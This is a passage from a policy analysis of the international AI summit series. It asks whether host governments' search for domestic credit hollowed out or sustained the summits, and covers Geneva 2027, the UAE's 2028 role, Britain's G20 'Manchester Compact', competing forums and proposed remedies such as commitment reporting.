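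The Swiss government estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, roughly a fifth of what one British department spent on the Bletchley Park summit. In 2025 it expected no additional cost to the state, because existing budgets, outside contributions and sponsors would pay. It has since promised that sponsors' money will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. This promise is sensible because governments may want to regulate the companies the event is about, but it covers only the official summit.

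Swiss businesses have other ways to use the week. The industry association digitalswitzerland is planning a large side event to connect Swiss organisations with important foreign ones, with the working title "Swiss/Global Hub for Trustworthy AI", according to its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. Its *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* describes the summit as a chance to present the country as "a premier location for trustworthy AI". S-GE, the agency that promotes Swiss exports and attracts foreign companies, followed its news about the summit with an advertisement for its investor handbook, which covers taxes and financing. These activities fit the innovation motive of 2025, and none of them requires a sponsor to influence the official agenda.

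### The UAE as host in 2028

The United Arab Emirates began claiming credit for its summit two years in advance. Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), a report from the state news agency, said hosting would reinforce the country's position as a global hub for advanced technology and a leading platform for AI governance. It also described the role as a sign of "growing international trust" in the UAE's approach. Hosting is weak evidence of such trust, since willing governments have usually been able to host.

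The same report said the UAE would co-chair the Geneva summit, a title the UAE has so far publicised much more than Switzerland has. Parmelin said that Switzerland looked forward to working with the UAE, but the Swiss government's main summit announcements do not name a co-chair. Dubai Eye's *UAE to host AI Impact Summit in 2028* likewise mentioned only an interest in collaborating. The two governments may have agreed on more than the Swiss have announced, since India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own.

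The UAE's rulers do not have to win elections, so the country gains more credit with investors and other governments than with voters. In New Delhi, Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, met both Modi and Parmelin. PMIndia described AI as a core pillar of relations between India and the UAE, in a statement that also covered an office in Gujarat for an Abu Dhabi insurance company.

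Until now the UAE has mostly supplied other hosts with announcements, including the largest pledge in Macron's Paris total. In 2028 it can invite foreign companies and governments to make theirs in the UAE. Its AI minister, Omar Al Olama, instead talked about building bridges and sharing expertise, and the state news agency also mentioned building capacity in developing countries. The New Delhi Declaration lacked funding for such work, which the UAE is rich enough to pay for.

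### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the chair of the G20 from the United States in December 2026. Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he wants to use Britain's year as chair to reach an agreement on AI. He asked for a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026). He compared the task with the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when G20 governments agreed on common principles and then carried them out at home.

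On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact", in evidence to a committee of MPs. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
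- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The independent checks are probably the hardest to agree on. In Seoul in 2024, ministers promised to promote credible outside testing, but China did not endorse their statement. Britain also wants other countries to agree to checks that it does not have at home, where testing is still voluntary. Koopman reported that Anthropic had declined to give the AI Security Institute access to its latest model before release.

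The compact has no text yet. The institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Burnham hopes for agreement when he hosts the leaders in Manchester in November 2027. Government scientists are working to a deadline set by a summit, as they did for Bletchley Park.

The compact's name also suits Burnham, who became mayor of Greater Manchester in 2017 and whose political philosophy is called "Manchesterism". Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, described this as regional investment and moving power out of Westminster. Writing in his first week as prime minister, they expected him to struggle to balance that programme with AI diplomacy. In their view, early access to advanced models was "not just a question of prestige and clout", because it also helped national security and growth.

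A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, made AI risks easier to explain to voters than in 2023, when Sunak had to ask them to care about models that did not exist yet. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reported that two days later Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, advised people to open a second bank account in case of similar attacks.

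Burnham's office announced the compact alongside several domestic measures. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Governments can more easily claim credit for a safer local hospital than for an international standard. But Burnham had promised two months earlier to put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency, so the attack explains the urgency of his November announcement better than the plan itself.

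He came to the subject late. According to Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Politico analysis, he admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI its own Cabinet minister. He also said that the issue had grown enormously in importance during his four months in office, a remark that some of his more technically minded colleagues mocked in WhatsApp messages. They had a point about his timing, but a late start is weak evidence that he was insincere. A politician looking only for an easy success would probably not have chosen a subject on which he had to win over Donald Trump.

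The compact gives British ministers a reason to wait before legislating on AI. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a comprehensive AI law, and the government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators, Business Quarter reported. Burnham's plan to agree international principles before legislating follows the order of events he described in 2008, and a country that depends on foreign AI companies has some reason to avoid acting alone. But the plan also lets ministers respond to questions about a bill by pointing to the negotiations for most of 2027. Burnham conceded that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before the Manchester summit, which weakens the case for waiting.

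### American resistance and the precedent of Gordon Brown

Trump rejected global controls on AI a few hours before Burnham's UN speech, attacking attempts to create a "globalist scheme" and saying America would "encourage it, not rein it in". Burnham responded by presenting Britain as an "honest broker" with good relations in Washington, Brussels and Beijing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham did not want to be a "doom-monger". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) agreed that Britain could use the G20 to lead, but warned that it needed the support of the United States and China.

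There may be some room for a deal. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the American government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, pointed out that the order rules out compulsory licensing and does not directly mention testing. In Putnam's terms, the American win-set might include a voluntary form of Burnham's independent checks, but almost certainly not a compulsory one. A voluntary compact would be easier to announce in Manchester, but Britain's institute would still depend on the companies' cooperation.

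Politico compared Burnham with Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, whose reputation rests partly on bringing rich countries together after the 2008 crash. Brown's experience suggests that hosting a summit may do more for a leader's reputation than for their chances of re-election, since he hosted his in April 2009 and lost the general election 13 months later. Burnham does not have to call an election until 2029.

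### Many forums for the same leaders

Geneva and Manchester also have to compete with other meetings. Tanner and colleagues counted several in about six weeks of the summer of 2026, including three in Geneva. Norway and Finland also launched an initiative the day before Burnham's UN speech, according to a Norwegian agency report in Teknisk Ukeblad (*Burnham*).

| Forum | Main convener | Meetings | Support so far |
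|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Switzerland, then the UAE | Geneva, June 2027; UAE, 2028 | 90 countries endorsed the last declaration |
| G20 | United States, then Britain | Miami, December 2026; Manchester, November 2027 | The compact has no signatories yet |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | United Nations | Geneva, July 2026; New York, May 2027 | Open to all 193 member states |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Shanghai, July 2026 | 29 countries signed the founding agreement |
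| Pax Silica | United States | Washington, June 2026 | 24 members; 35 countries signed a statement on AI opportunity |
| Initiative for international control of AI | Norway and Finland | New York, September 2026 | Over 20 countries |

Large powers can give most of their attention to the forums they control. The United States convened Pax Silica in Washington but sent only a senior adviser from the White House science office to speak at the UN dialogue. China had little presence in New Delhi, then presented its own plans to more than 1,400 guests in Shanghai. If both treat Geneva the same way, the Swiss may fill Palexpo without attracting officials who could commit the leading AI powers to anything.

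Competition seems to make conveners offer more. Britain is opening its institute's expertise to other countries. China presents its new organisation as a way to help countries build their own AI, and the American government has offered grants of up to $50 million linked to Pax Silica. Such offers of technology, money and advice attract members. Governments show much less sign of competing to propose stricter rules, which would put some members off.

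A choice of forums also makes it easier to avoid a demanding text. In Paris, Britain and the United States attracted headlines by refusing to sign. A government that dislikes the Manchester Compact could instead point to its signature on the American statement, which favours growth, or on China's agreement. The UN's consultations before its dialogue suggest that many governments would lean towards these alternatives. Governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most of the others put safety first.

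The initiative from Norway and Finland shows the benefit and the drawback of having rivals. Germany, Canada and Ireland joined it, and Burnham faced criticism for staying out. He replied in his UN speech that Britain's G20 plan could include proposals from others, such as Norway's. If he means it, the smaller countries have brought the G20 an idea that they could not have brought alone. Otherwise, more than 20 governments will have worked on a text that the year's most important host ignores.

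Following up on old promises is harder when a different country hosts the next meeting. In New Delhi, AI companies agreed to report their progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima scheme. G7 officials updated that scheme in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from Evian the next month did not mention it, so the subject lost attention without anyone cancelling anything. The Swiss could put the companies' reports on the agenda in Geneva, which would take little effort and give their summit a task that the other forums have neglected.

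Repetition can still be useful, however. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues organised saw growing agreement across the forums about the risks of AI. They attributed this partly to two scientific reports, one begun at Bletchley Park and the other from the UN's new panel. Yoshua Bengio has led work on both. Some of the institutions impressed them less. They described China's as more of "an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer without a public plan. The discussion was anonymous and convened by an American think tank, but participants criticised both the United States and China.

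The AI summits have an unexpected advantage over the UN dialogue in being planned further ahead. The General Assembly has authorised the dialogue to meet only once more, in May 2027. The summits have never had such a mandate, but they have hosts until 2028 because Switzerland and the UAE both wanted to host.

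## Comparing the cases: did the search for credit weaken the summits or drive them?

All four governments that have hosted an AI summit wanted credit for it, yet their summits produced very different results. In Seoul, 16 companies made safety promises that could be checked, but the organisers in Paris set aside no time to discuss them. The wish for credit can't by itself explain this difference because all the hosts had it, but they wanted credit for quite different things.

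| Question | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the host want at home? | A legacy for Sunak, a role for Britain after Brexit, technology investment | Progress towards third place in AI, standing for a president without a majority | Investment, and France as an AI hub | National pride, leadership of the Global South, investment |
| Did the agenda move towards it? | No earlier agenda existed | Partly: innovation and inclusivity joined safety | Yes, and the work on severe risks stopped | Yes, and the declaration left out "safety" and "risk" |
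| Did the summit create anything that would not otherwise have existed by then? | Yes: the international scientific report, and a firmer footing for the British institute | Yes: safety commitments from so many companies at once | Some: the Current AI foundation, a coalition on AI's energy use | Some: a company promise to test models in more languages, a library of AI projects |
| Did it outlast the host's interest? | Yes, through two changes of prime minister | Partly: South Korea's institute survived Yoon, but later hosts neglected the company commitments | Too early to say | Too early to say |

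The agenda moved further from safety with each new host. Bletchley Park neither supports nor weakens the hollowing-out claim on this point, because Sunak had no earlier host's agenda to replace.

The results also moved away from the original subject, safety, though partly because of the order of the summits. A country can found its first AI safety institute only once, so a later host who cared as much about safety as Sunak did would have had fewer new things to announce.

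### The case that credit-seeking hollowed out the summits

The claim that the search for credit hollowed out the summits is more convincing for the whole series than for any one summit. Each host after Britain added a subject in which it had something to sell or show. South Korea had low-power chips, France had nuclear electricity, and India had AI projects for the poor. Between Bletchley Park and New Delhi, the number of endorsers roughly tripled, while references to AI safety in the declaration fell from 15 to none. In Paris and New Delhi, the hosts also announced very large investment totals, which competed with the declarations for attention.

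Critics noticed the change at the time. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the statement that leaked on the first morning in Paris as "a vague, fluffy document" with no firm commitments and only a cursory reference to the aims of Bletchley Park. The CSIS researchers' findings on Paris and Mark Brakel's complaint about New Delhi support the same conclusion.

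The unfinished work on risk thresholds is better evidence than any count of words that the search for credit weakened the summits. Ministers promised the thresholds in Seoul, but neither declaration since then contains them or a plan to set them. Macron had little to gain at home from finishing work that Britain and South Korea had announced.

But supporters of the claim also have to show that a French or Indian government with no interest in publicity would have done the missing work. For France this is doubtful. A year before the summit, a government-appointed commission had largely dismissed the dangers of frontier AI as hype, so the government might have chosen much the same agenda out of conviction alone. The search for credit better explains why the organisers gave safety so little time in a week that covered many other subjects.

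### The case that credit-seeking drove them

Velasco and colleagues make the fullest case for the political-will claim. No government has to hold an AI summit, so a leader has to want one, and leaders are keener on an event they can fit to their country's interests. A leader's involvement gives officials a prestigious event at which to press other participants for promises.

The memo treats sustaining political will as a bigger problem than choosing between a loose and a rigid structure. It also says the early summits strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies. That would be a real benefit, but outsiders can hardly measure it.

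Velasco and colleagues published the memo on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, so they had only two successes to explain. Britain had hosted one and co-hosted the other. Two cases can't show whether the summits succeeded because hosts were free to shape them or because British officials worked hard on both. Velasco and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the determination of earlier hosts' leaders might explain the high-level commitment and that later hosts might lack the early ones' expertise in AI safety. France had the same freedom as Britain, but its summit achieved much less on safety.

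Several authors also had a stake in the summit series. Henry de Zoete, one of the four primary authors, was Sunak's adviser on AI until July 2024. He led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit and on setting up the safety institute, and was one of its chief negotiators for Seoul. Yoshua Bengio leads the scientific report commissioned at the first summit.

Their institution has since taken part in the summit process. In November 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) held a closed-door meeting in New Delhi that India's technology ministry had designated an official pre-summit event. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions* describes the meeting as helping to set the summit's agenda.

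In a July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues were less satisfied with the hosts' freedom. They welcomed the growing participation in Paris and New Delhi but wrote that informal structures and host-driven agendas were limiting the summits' long-term effect on policy. They did not want wider public engagement to take away from work on frontier AI.

### Deadlines, money, new themes and changes of government

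Summits have produced results most reliably by setting a fixed date. Kirton and Cormier (2015), in *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments*, quote the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter as saying that "the simple fact of a meeting drives a desire to have some notable outcome". British government scientists had findings ready for Bletchley Park, and Harris pressed for an executive order she could take to London.

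Many of the companies that made commitments at Seoul had published their safety frameworks by the Paris summit deadline, although they faced no penalty for missing it. A deadline can therefore push companies to publish even without penalties, but it doesn't ensure that the frameworks are good.

Research on other summits is mixed on whether deadlines help. Kirton and Rapson, in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, analysed 5,407 assessments of how members had carried out 277 promises made between 2008 and 2018. Compliance was about 15 per cent lower for promises that included a specific date. Kirton and Rapson think this is because a date makes a promise harder to keep. Kirton and Cormier summarise small studies of G7 promises on health, which found that one-year timetables improved compliance and longer ones reduced it. The companies in Seoul had about nine months until the next summit,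 while those in New Delhi have 16.

There is less evidence that attaching a leader's name to a summit leads to more funding. The team that became Britain's institute had its £100 million before Sunak announced the summit. Most of the money in the French and Indian totals was what companies might spend, and the New Delhi Declaration has no budget. Current AI's $400 million is the main exception. Leaders have been more successful at bringing ministers, executives and scientists together.

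A new host usually wants a new theme because credit, as Mayhew defines it, requires voters to believe that their own leader is responsible. Few will believe that of a task another country began. Bengio's report has avoided this problem because its secretariat is in the British institute, which has its own budget. Later hosts have not had to adopt the report as a theme or pay for its staff.

A change of government within a country has done less harm than one might expect. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, but Labour kept Sunak's institute, and Lee Jae Myung kept Yoon's slogan and his safety institute, though the institute has very few technical staff. The summits have lost more when passing from one host to the next than Britain lost when power passed from one party to another. Unlike a new prime minister, who inherits staff, a budget and officials who will defend them, a new host inherits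 little more than the text of a declaration.

### Other explanations for the change of agenda

Governments other than the hosts also influenced the agenda. Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his government disliked talk of AI risk. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) contrasts Harris's speech in 2023 with Vance's in 2025 to show how closely the summits are tied to geopolitics. He thinks the summits build momentum but are the wrong place for scientists to reach a consensus.

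The change of president explains the American delegation's behaviour, but it came too late to explain France's choice of theme. The Future of Life Institute was already using the name "AI Action Summit" in September 2024, two months before Trump won the election.

American pressure may still have affected the wording of the Paris statement. RUSI cites a report in The Times that the United States had demanded a text with no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. If that report is right, France resisted the demand about environmental impact, which was its own theme, since the final statement discusses AI's energy use at length. The statement does not mention existential risk, which French officials had never taken very seriously, but the Americans still refused to sign. The American demand and French preferences probably both contributed to the omission.

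Pressure from the US government explains more about the New Delhi summit, where the declaration was milder on safety than India's own working group had been. India wanted the United States to sign the declaration, and it did.

Another possibility is that AI itself had changed. By 2025 far more people and businesses were using it, and governments that had worried about future models now worried about missing the economic benefits. This was a good reason to add jobs, investment and access to the agenda, but not to drop severe risks, which the same progress made more pressing. At the time of the Paris summit, as RUSI noted, the head of Anthropic expected systems better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks as early as 2026. When more capable models arrived, Macron and Burnham both talked more about safety.

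Wider membership is the most plausible rival explanation. Most countries have no frontier AI company, and governments ranked capacity building first in the UN's consultations. A text for 90 countries will naturally devote more space to access than one for 28.

The Seoul summit helps to separate the effect of a new host from that of a longer guest list. According to Velasco and colleagues, it had the same participating governments and the same format as Bletchley Park. The agenda still moved slightly towards South Korea's interests, but safety remained on it. In Paris, both the host and the guest list changed, and the shift was much larger, so the guest list probably mattered a good deal. But hosts choose their guests, and France and India wanted large numbers partly for prestige, so some of this effect comes from the search for credit.

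### What research on other hosts has found

Leaders at other summits also think about audiences at home. *G20 summitry beyond global governance* (2024), a book chapter on the 17 G20 summits from 2008 to 2022, describes all the leaders as taking part "with one eye on the domestic reception". Researchers have used two main methods to measure whether hosts then do more about the subject of their summit.

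One test is to count how many promises a host keeps. Researchers at the University of Toronto have scored G7 members on 425 promises made between 1983 and 2013, from −1 for failure to +1 for full compliance. The average was +0.50, or 75 per cent on a scale from 0 to 100. Kirton and Cormier found that hosting made a country about five percentage points more likely to comply. They thought this was small, given how much control hosts have over the wording of the promises. Some of the increase may not reflect extra effort, because a host can favour promises it already intended to keep.

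Cormier (2018), in *Explaining G8 Compliance*, found a similar effect of hosting, 5.6 points, in 2,764 assessments. His whole statistical model, which also included the size of each economy and the number of ministers' meetings, explained less than half of 1 per cent of the variation in compliance. When he looked separately at economics, security and development, the effect of hosting was not statistically significant in any of them.

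Another of Cormier's models is more useful for judging remedies. The host's advantage was eight points when the G7 had no formal system for reporting on past promises, and disappeared when it had one. This difference was only weakly significant, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, this may be because hosting exposes one government to scrutiny while a reporting system exposes them all. His figures fit this explanation, since other members complied somewhat better once the system existed.

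More recent scores are also ambiguous. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 Evian summit, gives interim results for promises made at the 2025 summit in Canada. Canada, the host, shared first place with the EU at 93 per cent. France came last at 60 per cent, although it was the next host. Canada usually does well in these assessments, so its score may owe little to hosting.

The other approach is to follow what happens in host countries after a summit, as researchers have done with the UN climate conferences. About 2,000 people attended the first conference, and nearly 100,000 registered for the one in 2023. Chase-Lubitz (2025) writes in *The power and pageantry of the COP presidency* that many countries host more to prove their diplomatic clout than to address climate change.

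*Environmental Summits and Innovation* (Grechyna and Ofori, 2025) is an event study of innovation in countries before and after they hosted climate conferences. Hosts were granted about 35 per cent more patents a year from the seventh to the thirteenth year after the conference. The effect on environmental technology was limited, and in some countries negative.

This finding might encourage a government that wants to become an AI hub, but it would be less welcome to anyone hoping that hosts will work on their summit's subject. It is hard to see how a two-week conference could cause so many patents in unrelated fields a decade later. The study allowed for other influences and tried several methods, but governments that volunteer to host may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

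Hovi, Stankovic and Steinebach designed a more direct test in *Does Hosting a COP Summit Drive Climate Mitigation?* They compare the climate policies and emissions of hosts from 1995 to 2024 with those of similar countries that did not host within a five-year window. Hosts often announce ambitious targets or new ministries before a conference, and the test is meant to show whether emissions then fall. Nobody can yet do the same for AI summits, because there have been only four main hosts and AI safety has no common measure like tonnes of carbon dioxide.

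In the G20 research, Kirton and Rapson also found about 12 per cent higher compliance with promises in strongly binding language, such as "pledge", than with those in weaker language, such as "support". Compliance was nearly 10 per cent lower when a promise mentioned developing countries. They warn against assuming that the wording caused these differences, since their whole model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation. They count a statement as a commitment only if it is specific and measurable, so an agreement to "take note" of a charter, as in New Delhi, would hardly qualify.

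### Which claim fits the evidence better

The search for credit gave governments the political will to hold the summits, and it also explains much of how their agenda was hollowed out after Seoul. It led each host to put more effort into what it already wanted. Sunak wanted progress on safety, among other things, so the search for credit helped to produce a scientific report in 2023. The same motive helped to produce a week of investment announcements in 2025.

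On balance, the search for credit has done more good than harm. Without hosts who wanted something for themselves, the series would probably have stopped early or never begun. The scientific report and the companies' safety frameworks would then have come later, or fewer companies would have written frameworks. The Paris and New Delhi summits did not close any of the safety institutes or stop the scientific report. The main harm they did to safety was a missed opportunity, because leaders and executives met twice without taking the earlier work further. Missing such opportunities does more harm as models become more capable, so the harm could come to outweigh the good if later hosts do the same.

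The Geneva summit will be a useful test because the Swiss system makes it hard for one politician to claim the credit. If the Swiss get companies to account for their earlier promises, a summit may depend less on a leader's ambition than Velasco and colleagues suppose. If important leaders stay away and little happens, that argument will look stronger, although rival forums could also explain a poor turnout.

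### Proposed remedies

Complaints about publicity at summits began long before the AI summits. In *The G8's Role in the New Millennium*, Kokotsis and Daniels (1999) proposed that economic summits have less "pomp and circumstance" and cover fewer issues. They expected leaders to make fewer but better promises. Cutting ceremony would be risky for the AI summits, because it is part of what attracts hosts.

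Velasco and colleagues instead propose a summit with two tracks, so that hosts keep the ceremony but don't control the work on advanced AI. A core group of leading AI countries would set the agenda for governing advanced AI, with the main companies taking part. The host would choose the themes and guests for a broader track on the public benefits of AI. Under this plan, Macron could still have courted investors and Modi could still have held his exhibition.

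The Paris summit shows why the core group would need its own control over the agenda. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published beforehand by the British research centre GovAI, described safety as still a core component, within the "Trust" track. But France controlled all five tracks, and the work on severe risks stopped anyway. Leaders might also attend only the more upbeat track of a two-track summit and leave the other to officials.

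Another problem is deciding who belongs to the core group. The memo suggests 15 countries and the EU, including the United States, China, India and the UAE, and would let only members bid to host. Its provisional list leaves out Switzerland, the host of the 2027 summit, which therefore could not have bid. The omission is awkward because the memo also recommends neutral venues.

COP31, the 2026 climate conference, is a precedent for separating the prestige of hosting from control of the talks. Türkiye and Australia divided the roles of host and president, an arrangement that Global Observatory's *Whose COP Is It Anyway?* (2026) calls rare. If they disagreed, they were to keep consulting until both were satisfied. That could easily lead to deadlock, so an AI summit would need a clearer rule for settling disagreements.

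Dividing a summit could also keep hosting affordable. The ecbi, an initiative that supports climate negotiators, warns that climate conferences have grown so large that the most vulnerable countries can no longer afford to host them (ecbi, 2024). If AI summits keep growing as they did in New Delhi, poorer countries will struggle to host them too.

A troika, in which the past, present and next hosts plan together, would be easier to set up, and the G20 already has one. Under the memo's version, the three hosts would agree on a plan for several years, and each would keep the final say over what its own summit produced. But the present troika would be India, Switzerland and the UAE, none of which has made the most capable models its theme, so the three could cooperate well and still neglect those models. Continuity would help only if the hosts were continuing worthwhile work, and the thresholds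 from Seoul are now three hosts back.

A small secretariat would help with this because it could keep track of promises that current hosts had no part in making. The memo favors a small core team that stays from one summit to the next, alongside staff appointed by the host, over a large permanent body, which it warns would be expensive and slow to negotiate. Choosing where to house the secretariat is also delicate. The OECD has the experience, but its members are mostly rich countries and China is not among them. Governments have shown little urgency about this, and in July 2026 Velasco and colleagues still described the secretariat as ad hoc.

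Of the remedies, reporting on earlier promises has the best evidence and needs the least agreement. Kirton and Cormier found that meetings of G7 ministers did not improve compliance on their own, but raised its likelihood by two or three percentage points when the G7 also had a formal system for reporting on past promises. For promises on sustainable development, the increase was 25 points, though that estimate was much less certain.

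An AI summit could start with a session where companies report on what they promised in Seoul and New Delhi. Hosts may be reluctant to arrange it, since they want the same companies to attend and invest. Outsiders can do part of the job. In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI promises to track progress on past and future summit commitments. Its members include several of the companies it would be checking, so governments should not leave the task to it alone.
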